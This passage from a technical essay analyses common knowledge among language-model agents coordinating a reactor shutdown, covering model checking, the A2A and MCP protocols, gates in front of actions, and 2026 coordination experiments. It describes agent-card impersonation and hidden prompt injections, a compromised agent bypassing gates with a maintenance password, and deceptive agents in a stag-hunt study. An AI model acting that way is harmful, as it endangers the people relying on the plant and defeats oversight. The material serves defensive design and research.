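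How large p must be depends on the stakes. Halting is worth the risk if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × L, that is, if p is greater than L/(L + M). If halting alone is a thousand times as bad as halting together is good, p must be above about 99.9%. As L grows, the threshold approaches 100%. Gonczarowski and Moses find a similar link in their attack games. If a failed attack is infinitely bad, the generals can attack only with common knowledge in the new sense. If it is finitely bad, they need a version of common p-belief instead.

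High probability makes failures rare but no less harmful. In about one hazard in 500,000, at least one recipient gets no copy, and the heating agent halts without that recipient. If a thousand plants each had a hazard every week, this would happen at one of them about once every ten years. The heating agent could not distinguish that run from the others.

The figure also holds only if the copies are lost independently. If they all cross the same link, and that link is down 1% of the time, sending three copies is no better than sending one, and p falls to about 99%. An engineer who needs 99.9% would then have to add a second link.

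## When a verdict about a model carries over to AI agents

A verdict of "common knowledge" is about a model, as the 99.9998% figure is, and it may be wrong for the real machines and networks that the agents run on. Language-model agents are also harder to model than the simple processors in the theorems.

Before a program can check anything, someone has to write down at least five things. For the reactor, they might be:

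- message types: an order to halt at a stated time, and nothing else
- views: the orders an agent has stored, and the reading of its clock
- possible actions: sending an order, halting, or doing nothing
- fault model: every message arrives within one second, and no agent crashes
- number of agents: three, from start to finish

Alpturer and colleagues specify the same things for consensus protocols. Their starting states also include a complete list of the failures that will occur, so each starting state leads to exactly one run. A language-model agent's prompt doesn't determine its run, because what the agent does also depends on random numbers and on what its tools return. The modeller has to include these in the starting state or let the model branch into every outcome they could produce.

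### When a "yes" carries over

The model doesn't have to match the real system exactly, as long as it errs in the right direction. To see which direction that is, pair every real point p with a point p* that represents it in the model. If the check finds that a plain fact is common knowledge, this carries over to the real system under three conditions:

1. Coverage: every real point has a counterpart in the model.
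2. Views: if an agent has the same view at two real points, it also has the same view at their counterparts. The model may ignore differences that the agent can see, but it may not add any.
3. Truth: if the fact is true at a counterpart, it is true at the real point.

Suppose the fact is common knowledge at p*. Take any path from p through the real system, where each step joins two points that some member of the group can't distinguish. Every point on the path has a counterpart in the model, and a member who can't distinguish two neighbouring points can't distinguish their counterparts either, so the counterparts form a path from p*. Because the fact is common knowledge at p*, it is true at the last counterpart, and so at the last real point. This works for any path, so the fact is true at every point reachable from p in the real system, which makes it common knowledge at p.

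Extra runs that could never happen can't make a "yes" wrong, because the argument puts no limit on what else the model contains. A "yes" for the reactor requirement, "if any agent is halting, it is common knowledge that all three are", carries over in the same way, provided that the model also shows an agent as halting whenever it really is halting.

Leaving a single possible run out of the model can make the verdict false. In the model, the timestamped order to halt at 12:00:05 is common knowledge from 12:00:01. Suppose the modeller overlooked that the cooling agent's software can restart and lose the stored order. After a restart, the cooling agent can't tell whether an order was given that day. The heating agent can't rule out that this has happened, so the order isn't common knowledge even on days without a restart.

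A model also fails the coverage condition if each of its rounds ends for all agents at once, but the real rounds end at slightly different moments for different agents.

The truth condition fails if the model counts a valve as closed as soon as an agent sends the command. A real valve can stick open, and agents can't have common knowledge that a valve is closed when it is open.

### Why "the agent does not know" works the other way

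In a generous model, the point that prevents an agent from knowing a fact may belong to a run that can't happen. The real agent could then know the fact even though the agent in the model doesn't.

Three cryptographers want to know whether the National Security Agency paid for their dinner, but if one of them paid, the other two must not know who it was. The example therefore combines a requirement that agents know something with a requirement that they not know something. Suppose the modeller assumes fair coins, but in reality every coin always lands heads. All the coins then match, so a cryptographer who paid is the only one to announce a mismatch, and everyone who understands the system can identify the payer.

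The model with fair coins covers every real run, because the real coins all land heads and three heads is one of the model's possible outcomes. A positive verdict about common knowledge therefore carries over, so when the agency pays, it becomes common knowledge that none of the three paid. But the model also contains runs with tails, which make a checker wrongly report that the payer stays anonymous.

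To carry over "the agent does not know", the modeller needs the reverse guarantee, that every point the agent can't rule out in the model represents a point it can't rule out in reality. A formula such as "the supervisor knows that the feed agent does not know" needs guarantees in both directions.

| Result of the check | If the model has extra runs or blurs views | If the model omits real runs or sharpens views |
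|---|---|---|
| A plain fact is common knowledge | still correct | may be wrong |
| An agent does not know a plain fact | may be wrong | still correct |
| No agent ever halts alone | still correct | may be wrong |
| The agents halt together in some run | may be wrong | still correct |

The last row matters because a protocol that never halts any agent also never halts one agent alone. A generous model can show that the shutdown is safe, but not that it ever works. To show that it can work, the engineer needs only one successful test of the real system, not a model.

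### How language-model agents strain the assumptions

An agent that writes free text can send more different messages than anyone could list, but the modeller can sort them into a few types. This is safe for a "yes" verdict because it only makes the agents' views in the model less detailed. However, the model must include everything a recipient might do after reading a message of each type. If the modeller files "we should probably wind down around noon" under "other", and the cooling agent treats it as an order, the model is missing a run that can really happen. Engineers can avoid this by having ordinary code read the orders and accept only those in a fixed format that gives the halting time and the participants' names.

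A language-model agent's view is roughly what its context window currently holds, plus its fixed weights. When software cuts the oldest messages or replaces them with a summary to stay within the context limit, the agent can't distinguish between histories that leave the same text in the window.

Suppose the software summarises the cooling agent's context at 12:00:03, and the summary may leave out the order to halt at 12:00:05. The heating agent can't see the summary, so it can't rule out that the cooling agent now has the same view as on a day without an order. The order therefore stops being common knowledge at 12:00:03, even in runs where the summary mentions it. In a model with perfect recall, the order would remain common knowledge, because the modelled agents could distinguish situations that the real agents can't.

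Random sampling makes it hard for a model of the system to cover everything an agent might do. Under plain random sampling, a language model gives almost every text a probability above zero. If an agent can halt the heating directly, a complete model of the system includes runs in which it does so for no reason, so no check can show that the agents always halt together. Turning off the randomness doesn't help much, because the modeller would still have to know how the agent responds to every possible input.

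It is easier to let the modelled agent propose anything at any time and have ordinary code decide which proposals take effect. This model covers whatever the real agent may propose, so the modeller doesn't need to know the agent's prompt, weights or motives. The model is also small, because an agent that may do anything needs no internal state. But the proof can't rely on the agent's good judgement.

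Tool calls take time. In a simple model, "halt" is one step, but in practice the agent issues a call, the tool receives it, the equipment responds, and the agent later gets a result. Until then, the agent doesn't know whether the equipment has stopped. If these delays vary, three agents that issue their calls at the same moment can stop the equipment at different moments. The modeller should therefore treat the call, its effect and the reply as separate events.

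Agents may also start other agents during a run. Halpern and Moses allow for processors that "wake up" late and have an empty history until then. Suppose the heating agent may start a fourth agent to run a backup valve, and the group includes all four. Before it starts, the fourth agent has the same empty view whatever is happening in the plant. It can't distinguish between any two points where it hasn't started, so no new event can become common knowledge in the group before it starts.

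The group should therefore contain only the agents that are running. Its membership then varies from run to run, as the set of non-faulty agents does in a consensus protocol, and an agent may be unsure who belongs to it. The order could instead list the participants, and the software could prevent new agents from controlling equipment until the participants have carried out the order. A verdict for three agents also may not hold for four. In gossip with a clock, for example, adding a fourth agent destroys common knowledge.

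Crash and omission models don't cover agents that lie. Alpturer and colleagues note that if faulty agents can behave arbitrarily, deterministic consensus is possible only when 3t is less than n, where t is the number of faulty agents and n is the total number of agents. Four agents is therefore the smallest group that can tolerate one liar. This limit applies when agents can't use unforgeable signatures to prove who sent what.

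Even four agents wouldn't make the reactor safe, because the guarantees of consensus protocols cover only the non-faulty agents. A compromised cooling agent that controls the cooling directly can switch it off at any time, whatever the other agents know.

### What the messaging protocols guarantee

Two open standards show how much a modeller can assume about the network. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents built by different companies delegate tasks to each other. Google launched it in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data. The table draws on the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* and, for MCP over the web, on the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*.

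| | A2A 1.0 | MCP, revision of 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order | all streams for one task carry the same events in the same order | each request travels separately, so a later one may arrive first |
| Delivery | a reconnecting client may have missed messages; for push notifications, the sender must try at least once but may later give up | a broken stream cannot resume |
| Duplicates | possible for push notifications | a client that retries may repeat an action |
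| Limit on delivery time | none | none |
| Cancelling | the agent tries, but may not succeed | the server should stop "as soon as practical" |

The A2A rule about order lets agents use a count of events as the "clock" for timestamped common knowledge, provided every agent stays connected to the same task. Each agent counts the events it has received, and they all act after event 12, for example, though not at the same moment.

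But under the specification, messages also "MUST NOT be considered a reliable delivery mechanism for critical information". When a client reconnects, it first receives the current state of the task, even if it missed earlier messages. Engineers should therefore store a halt order in the task, as one of its outputs, and not only announce it in a message. But a restart erases the default task store, which keeps everything in memory, as Ghumare (2026) points out in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers.

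The July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions, making the protocol stateless (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that must remember something between calls now gives the client an identifier to send back with the next call. Without a session, a lost connection can leave an agent in the same position as the two generals. If the response stream closes, the server must treat the request as cancelled. So if the connection fails while the heating agent is waiting for a halt command to finish, the agent can't tell whether the equipment stopped before the server cancelled the command. It can ask again, but the new connection may also fail.

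Neither standard guarantees the one-second delivery limit that the reactor agents' timestamped order depends on. A2A recommends a time limit of 10 to 30 seconds for a single push notification request. Engineers who rely on these specifications alone have to assume that messages may get lost, and Theorem 5 of Halpern and Moses then rules out common knowledge of a new sensor reading. The clock and the delivery limit have to come from the underlying network and hardware.

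The fault model also has to include impostors. A2A agents publish "agent cards", which list their abilities and their address. Ghumare describes how an attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, or hide instructions in the card's descriptions that then end up in another agent's prompt. A digital signature on the card shows that nobody has altered it, but not that its owner is trustworthy.

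### Common knowledge that agents cannot use

Agents may have common knowledge and still fail to act on it. Under the definition used so far, an agent knows everything that follows from its view, however hard it is to work out. Suppose a reliable broadcast gives all three reactor agents an encrypted order to halt and the public key used to encrypt it. Only one order could have produced that text, so the order follows from each agent's view and is common knowledge among them, even though none of them can read it.

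Language-model agents can fail in more ordinary ways, such as overlooking an order in the middle of a long context or miscalculating how many seconds remain. A checker can't detect these errors because it compares the agents' views and doesn't simulate their reasoning.

Halpern and Moses mention other definitions that stay closer to what a processor can do. In one, a processor knows a fact only if the fact appears explicitly in a designated part of its memory. Others take the processor's computing power into account. Halpern and Moses also give a very broad definition, in which any rule may determine what each processor "believes", provided that the beliefs depend only on that processor's history. The beliefs count as knowledge if they are true at every point of the system.

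An engineer could apply the broad definition to language-model agents by asking them questions and treating each "yes" as a belief. The history would have to include the random numbers used to sample the answer. But these beliefs are knowledge only if the agents answer wrongly in no possible run, and no number of questions can establish that.

Theorem 5 holds for every definition of knowledge that meets these two requirements. The impossibility results for lossy networks therefore apply however intelligent the agents are, and switching to another such definition doesn't avoid them. Positive results are weaker because they show only that the information is available to the agents, not that the agents can use it.

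To act, an agent needs a condition it can evaluate quickly, like the one Alpturer and colleagues obtained from MCK for three agents: "this agent has seen the value, and it is round 2". A few lines of ordinary code can evaluate that condition without working out what any agent knows.

### Do copies of one model share common knowledge?

Copies of one language model start with the same weights and often the same instructions. Halpern and Moses, following Clark and Marshall, distinguish two ways for a group to gain common knowledge. The members can belong to the same community, such as licensed drivers, who all know what a red light means, or they can be present together when something happens. For processors, belonging to a community corresponds to receiving the same information before joining the system.

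Shared weights and instructions can make a rule common knowledge. If every agent in every possible run is a copy of the same model with the same halting rule, "all agents have this rule" is true at every point, so it is common knowledge. But this requires that there are no exceptions. During an upgrade, the cooling agent may still have the old instructions while the others have the new ones. If the heating agent can't tell whether the cooling agent has been upgraded, the rule isn't common knowledge, even after every agent has received the upgrade.

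Being copies doesn't help the agents share what happens later. If only the heating agent has seen a sensor reading, the reading isn't in the other copies' views and has to reach them by message. An agent that reasons "the others are copies of me, so they will halt when I do" may be right if they have seen exactly what it has seen, but it usually can't know that they have. The proof of Theorem 5 doesn't require the agents to differ, so it also covers copies.

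Copies would share everything they know only if their views always matched, as when several processors base all their knowledge on one shared memory. Separate sensors, tool results or random numbers are enough to make their views differ at times.

Using copies can also undermine the fault model. If a hidden instruction in a document takes over one copy, it will probably work on the others too. A modeller who assumes that at most one agent is compromised is treating attacks as independent. When three copies read the same documents, it is safer to assume that all three may be compromised at once.

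### A gate in front of the action

Engineers can avoid many of these problems by not letting the language models control the equipment. Each agent can only propose a halt, and a small conventional program called the gate sends the halt command to the equipment once a fixed condition holds.

For the reactor, each of the three agents has its own gate. When an agent proposes a halt, its gate sends all three gates, including itself, an order to halt five seconds later. A gate carries out the halt once it has stored an order in the correct format and its clock has reached the time in the order. The order is common knowledge among the gates well before they act if they share a clock, every order arrives within one second, and no gate fails.

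The check now has to cover only the gates. Each gate has a clock and a few stored orders, so its views are easy to describe, and shortening an agent's context can't erase an order. The model represents the agents only as a source of proposals, which may come at any time and for any reason. The check therefore doesn't need to model free text, sampling or deception, as long as the agents can affect the gates and the equipment only through their proposals.

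A compromised agent can still propose a halt when there is no hazard. All three gates then halt together, which interrupts production but doesn't damage the vessel. The agent can also fail to propose a halt during a real hazard. The gates can't prevent that, so the engineer may want a separate sensor that triggers them directly.

A single gate for all the equipment would be simpler because no group would need common knowledge. But if that gate failed, the plant would lose its whole shutdown system. Even if it worked, its commands to the feed, heating and cooling would still have to take effect at the same moment.

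Recent work suggests that AI can produce machine-checked proofs for programs of this kind. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem, in which the language model Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

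The proofs cover 239 test programs that feed input into the libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions for inputs under 64 megabytes. An assertion is a condition in the code that must be true whenever the program reaches it. A gate's main requirement can be written as an assertion, just before the line that sends the halt command, that there is a stored order and that its time has come. A halt order is also far below the 64-megabyte limit.

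*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude needed 180 million lines of proof, or about 750,000 per test program. A computer checks these lines, but people still have to read the statement they prove and decide whether it is the right one. This is much easier for a gate with one condition than for a large program with hundreds.

Even with a proof for each gate, proving that the gates halt together requires a separate argument about messages and clocks, for example by the induction rule. The argument's length is unlikely to be an obstacle. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote 13 million lines in the proof language Lean in 11 days, working largely on its own.

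Both kinds of proof depend on assumptions about the world. The proofs for the libraries apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, so they don't cover a defective chip. Nobody can prove from the gates' code that the network delivers every order within a second, that the clocks agree, or that a valve closes when it receives the command. The equipment must also accept commands only from the gates. If an agent finds a maintenance password and switches off the cooling directly, the gates don't stop it, and the model doesn't include that run.

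Engineers can test some of these assumptions while the plant is running. Each gate can record how long every order took to arrive. If an order takes longer than a second, the model lacks a run that happens, and engineers can no longer rely on any "yes" that depended on the limit. A year without a late order is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the next order will arrive in time.

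## What language-model agents do when they must coordinate

The gates protect the reactor from agents that behave badly, but each gate works only after a language model proposes a halt, and many groups of agents have no gates. In 2026, several research teams tested how well such groups coordinate.

A group of agents can fail to coordinate because they lack information, like the generals when their messenger gets lost. They may also have all the information they need but draw the wrong conclusion or fail to act on the right one. Checking whether a simple program would have succeeded with the same messages helps tell these cases apart. If it would have, the agents had enough information, and a better network won't solve the problem.

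### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents an easy task. Each agent starts with a whole number from 0 to 50, and they must all agree on any one of the starting numbers. In every round, each agent sends all the others a proposal and a short justification, and every message is delivered. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

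Even without faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 games ended in a valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for the model Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. It also fell from 46.6% with 4 agents to 33.3% with 16. Most of the failed games ran out of time, which would be dangerous in a plant shutdown because the plant would keep running.

Agents running a simple program would have finished in two rounds, by announcing their starting numbers in round 1 and switching to the lowest number they had seen in round 2. The language-model agents therefore had enough information about the numbers, but they had no shared rule for choosing one. Their prompt told them to look at what most agents were proposing, which doesn't help much when all the proposals differ. Sierra Miranda and Studer proved for two agents that a choice is common knowledge only if the strategy behind it is. But the agents had up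 to 50 rounds in which they could have suggested a rule in their justifications.

Mentioning in the prompt that faulty agents might exist lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although every agent was honest in both cases. Adding just one faulty agent to a group of eight honest ones made agreement collapse.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. In theory, a suitable algorithm lets 15 honest agents agree despite up to seven faulty ones. The copies agreed in 70% of games with no faulty agents, 10% with two and 30% with four. These figures are rough, since each comes from only ten games.

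Anand and Pappas then added a filter from classical control theory. If up to t agents may be faulty, ordinary code removes the t lowest and t highest proposals before the model sees them. With the filter, the agents agreed in about 100% of games. Even when no agents were faulty, a filter set to expect six faulty agents raised the success rate from 60% to 100%. Since the filter shows the agents fewer proposals, missing messages can't have caused the original failures.

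### Acting at the same time

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests agents on the dining philosophers problem, a classic problem about shared resources. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, each holds one fork and nobody can eat, which is called a deadlock. Each agent plays one philosopher and sees only the two forks next to it, and all five act at once.

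Without messages, the agents deadlocked in 25% of games with GPT-5.2, 55% with Claude Opus 4.5, 70% with Grok 4.1, 77% with Llama 4 Maverick and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose their actions at random deadlocked in only 13%, although the difference between them and GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept the worst model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and changed its instructions or its means of communication:

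| Change | Games that ended in deadlock |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages before each action | 0% |
| Prompt: think about what the others will do | 5% |
| Prompt: sometimes wait a turn or two before taking a fork | 0% |
| Prompt: even-numbered agents take the right fork first, odd-numbered agents the left | 0% |

The last prompt gives the agents no information about what the others are doing. It works because it makes some neighbours reach for the same fork first. One gets it and the other is left with none, so the agents can't all end up holding one fork each. The original failure therefore came from how the agents acted, and a fixed rule was enough to prevent it.

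The prompt about waiting works even though language models aren't good at acting randomly. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which studied choices made without communication, found that models told to choose uniformly at random don't fully succeed.

One round of messages changes little because all the agents send them at once. In a model of this game, everyone's plans become common knowledge after the round, but the plans can still clash, and the agents can't revise them before acting. With three rounds they can, but they then did what they had announced only 76% of the time. That was good enough for sharing forks, but if each of the three reactor agents followed its announced plan that often, independently of the others, all three would halt as announced only 44% of the time.

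Agents can score highly in such a test without achieving anything. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), a game in which nobody eats can earn a reward of 1.0 if it ends without a deadlock or a penalty for idleness.

### Knowing that a message is missing

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, tested a game closer to the reactor, a stag hunt with four agents. If all four choose the stag, each gets 10 points. If any agent chooses a hare instead, those that chose the stag get nothing. An agent that chooses a hare always gets 3 points. Before each of the five rounds, every agent broadcasts a non-binding one-word message. The agents ran on four different models: Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek.

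When all the agents were honest, all four chose the stag in 77% of rounds. El Mir and colleagues then made one agent always announce "stag" and choose the hare, which made a joint hunt impossible. The other three agents' reasoning showed that they noticed the deception after the first round, yet over the whole game they still chose the stag half the time and got nothing for it. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to the hare for good, while Qwen and Llama usually kept choosing the stag.

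In another test, all the agents were honest, but each saw messages only from its two neighbours in a ring. All four chose the stag in 5% of rounds when the prompt explained this restriction and in 100% when it didn't. The restriction was the same in both cases, so the missing messages alone can't explain the difference. El Mir and colleagues suggest that telling agents about the restriction makes them less certain about the player whose messages they can't see.

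The comparison is partly confounded, because the prompt without the explanation also left out the number of players. Even when everyone could see every message, the shorter prompt raised the rate from 70% to 100%. The agents who worried also had reason to, because they didn't know what the fourth player had announced.

### Seeing only part of the group

In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026), 36 agents must all choose the same colour, red or blue. Half earn slightly more if the group settles on red, and half if it settles on blue, but no agent earns anything unless all 36 agree. Each agent sees only the choices of its neighbours in a network. Depending on the version, agents can message the whole network, only their neighbours, or no other agents.

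Six open models reached agreement in 165 of 2,160 games (7.6%), and ChatGPT 5.6-sol did so in 129 of 180 (72%). People in comparable experiments succeeded in 18% to 95% of games across conditions. The open models succeeded only when they could message the whole network, while ChatGPT 5.6-sol often succeeded when it could message only its neighbours or no one. It was also quicker than the open models to give up its preferred colour when most of its neighbours had chosen the other one. The open models could see their neighbours' choices too, so their failures can't all have been due to a lack of information.

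But ChatGPT 5.6-sol never succeeded without messages in a network of nine groups of four with only a few links between groups. Here the agents really did lack information. Suppose an agent and everyone it can see have chosen red. Because the game hasn't ended, it can infer that somebody elsewhere has chosen blue, but it can't tell whether only one agent has or most of the network has. A standing rule such as "always choose red" would have solved the problem, but without messages the agents couldn't agree on one during the game. When they could message their neighbours, they succeeded in some games, but took longer than in other networks.

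### Reasoning about what others know

Researchers can also test reasoning separately from action by giving a single model all the information and asking what an agent knows. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) does this with the muddy children puzzle and six variants, each with ten agents. The prompt contains the announcement, what the agent sees and all the earlier answers. The model must say whether its own forehead is muddy in the first round in which the agent can work this out.

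In the usual version of the muddy children puzzle, where each child sees everyone else, the four models in the main analysis were almost perfect, even when the story was about gymnasts or tenants instead of children. But a model that recognises this version can get the answer just by counting, because if k children are muddy and the father says that at least q are, the muddy children know they are muddy in round k − q + 1.

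The shortcut disappears if each child sees only a random selection of the others. The models then have to work out which possibilities each round of answers rules out. On the classic stories, GPT-5's score fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.34, and Qwen 3-235B's fell from 1.00 to 0.58. A program can solve these puzzles by checking at most 1,024 combinations of muddy and clean children, so this is a failure of reasoning. Gabay and colleagues excluded five other models that did no better than chance on the usual version. The prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, which puts models that don't reason before they reply at a disadvantage.

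*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how models' performance changes with depth, the number of nested beliefs in a question. A typical question is "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" This is easy if all four watched somebody move the cake and saw each other watching, because that one event settles every level. In an older benchmark, Hi-ToM, the researchers found that only 2.5% of the four-level questions depend on four different events. They wrote stories in which every level depends on a different event, and asked models 200 questions at each depth. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

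| Model | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels | 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

When the models were wrong, they often relied on an event that answers a question with fewer levels. People also found the stories hard. They answered about 9% of questions correctly at four and five levels, although they weren't allowed to reread the text.

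Agents like these can't establish common knowledge by working through the levels one at a time (what each agent knows, what each knows the others know, and so on). Tying a joint action to a public event is therefore safer than asking the agents what they think the others know, because a public event establishes every level at once.

A program can also do the reasoning. In HopTrace, a method by You and colleagues, a language model reads the story once and lists who saw each event and who knew about that. A short program then answers the questions. With GPT-6 Sol, HopTrace answered 76% of questions correctly at four levels, compared with 42% when the model reasoned step by step. The remaining errors come from the model's list, since the program applies its rules exactly.

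*Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a program that tracks conversations between language models as they happen. In its muddy children example, with three children, two of them muddy, the program keeps a list of the possible situations. The list shrinks from eight to seven after the father's announcement, to four after nobody can answer, and then to one. At each stage the program can compute what is common knowledge, assuming every child hears every word.

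### A proposed test for approximate common knowledge

None of these experiments tests whether a group of language-model agents has common knowledge. In *Who Knows Who Knows?*, a short paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), Song and colleagues outline an experiment that would come closer. The agents explore a grid, work out the colour of a key and have to unlock a door at the same time. They communicate through a transcript they can all read.

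Song and colleagues count a fact as approximate common knowledge if three things happen within a short period:

- The agents agree about the fact and about what the others believe.
- They confirm this to each other in messages such as "I know that you know".
- Nobody changes their mind for at least three turns.

One paper proposes comparing free conversation with two kinds of prompt, one that asks agents to state their own beliefs and one that also asks what they think the other agents believe. It predicts that the second prompt will work best, with agreement of at least 90%, but reports no results.

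The criteria would also accept groups that don't have common knowledge. After a few successful deliveries, the two generals agree about the plan, have acknowledged each other's messages and have no reason to change their minds, yet neither can safely attack. In the proposed experiment, common knowledge depends more on the agents sharing a transcript than on what they write in it. If every agent reads each message in the same turn in every possible run, the message is common knowledge even if nobody replies "I know that you know". If an agent may miss a message, such replies can't make it common knowledge.

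### A guard that checks what one agent knows

Two other proposals put a program between the language models and their actions. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026) uses the gossip setting, where agents share secrets in private calls. A language model suggests a call, and a symbolic guard checks the condition for that call against an exact record of the calls so far. For example, if agent a may call b only while a doesn't know b's secret, the guard allows a's first call to b and blocks the second.

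In Nasiri and colleagues' model, each agent gives a positive weight to every history it considers possible, and it knows a fact if the fact has probability 1. They prove that changing the weights never changes the guard's decision, as long as all the weights stay positive. A single history in which the fact is false keeps the probability below 1, however unlikely that history is.

They also prove that a program can always evaluate the guard's condition if the condition is non-nested and refers only to who holds which secret and what individual agents know about this. The proof translates the condition into the language that Apt and Wojtczak showed to be decidable. A third result limits the average number of attempts the agents need. For example, if they are at most 10 steps from their goal, no call undoes progress, and the model suggests a useful call at least 20% of the time, they need at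 most 50 attempts on average.

The guard doesn't check common knowledge, and Nasiri and colleagues explicitly exclude it from their decidability theorem. Adding such a check looks easy, because the weights don't affect which histories are reachable and Apt and Wojtczak's result already covers non-nested formulas with the common-knowledge operator C. But the check would help only pairs of agents, since larger groups can't gain common knowledge through gossip. Nasiri and colleagues report no measurements and say that experiments are under way.

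### A gate for agents that disagree

*Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Shan, Zhang and Liu, 2026) studies agents that interpret the same evidence differently. In its main test, three agents running on Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi read a report about a software vulnerability and fill in a form with five fields, where they can also enter "unknown" or "conflicting". A single authorised agent merges the forms, and a gate then tries every possible value for the unresolved fields. The gate authorises an action, such as installing a patch immediately, only if a fixed policy recommends the same action every time.

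The gate allows an action only if it is right in every situation that the form leaves open, which is the same idea as the definition of knowledge. Shan and colleagues prove that if one way of merging the forms always leaves at least as many possibilities open as another, it never leads to an action that the other wouldn't. They also prove that an unauthorised agent can't influence the decision as long as the system rejects its attempts to change the merged form. These results require that each field has a finite list of values and that the policy gives exactly one answer for every completed form. The language has no knowledge operators.

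Shan and colleagues used 36 recorded cases to test different ways of merging. The gate should refuse to act in 12 of the cases and choose an action in the other 24.

| How the forms are merged | Wrongly authorised actions (of 12) | Cases decided (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Any disagreement becomes "conflicting" | 0 | 17 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 20 |
| The last form to arrive replaces the others | 2 to 4, depending on the order | 19 to 22 |
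| A definite value overrides "unknown" | 6 | 21 |

The first two rows differ by one case, which illustrates how the method works but doesn't show that it is safer in general. The gate also can't detect an error that all three agents make.

Shan and colleagues cite Halpern and Moses on common knowledge but don't check for it. Their gate determines which action the evidence supports, and a single program then decides. If several agents had to carry out that action simultaneously, they would still need common knowledge that the gate had authorised it.

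### What a sample of runs can show

Experiments can show that a group lacks common knowledge. If one agent halts alone in even a single test, the protocol doesn't guarantee a joint halt. Even in runs where all the agents halted together, if that agent had the same view when it halted as it did in the failed test, it couldn't rule out that it was halting alone, so it wasn't common knowledge that all the agents were halting.

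Successful tests can't show that agents have common knowledge, because common knowledge depends on every possible run. In El Mir and colleagues' ring, agents who didn't know about the restriction all chose the stag in all 100 rounds, but none of them saw the message from the agent opposite. If one agent had announced "hare" and meant it, the agent opposite could have seen the same two messages as before and chosen the stag in vain. So it wasn't common knowledge that everyone would choose the stag.

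Repeating a test reduces this uncertainty slowly. Three rounds of messages prevented deadlock in all 20 of Hasan and BusiReddyGari's games, but that result is compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16%. As a rule of thumb, n successful runs in a row show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. An engineer who wants to show that agents halt separately in fewer than one in a million hazards therefore needs about three million successful tests in a row.

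Even that many tests cover only the conditions in which the agents ran. In Anand and Pappas's experiment, the filter kept working with more faulty agents than the theory allows, but those agents always pushed for very high or very low numbers, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer attacker could choose numbers within the honest agents' range. The theoretical limit covers such attackers too.

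Success rates also depend on the model and the prompt. Most of the consensus experiments used small or older models. Newer models may do much better, judging by the gap between the open models and ChatGPT 5.6-sol in Jones and colleagues' game. But an upgrade could make coordination worse, so engineers have to repeat their tests after each upgrade.

Testing is still the best way to find out how often agents propose a halt when there is a hazard, a rate that no proof about the gates can establish. It can also reveal behaviour missing from the model, which the engineer must then add before repeating the check.
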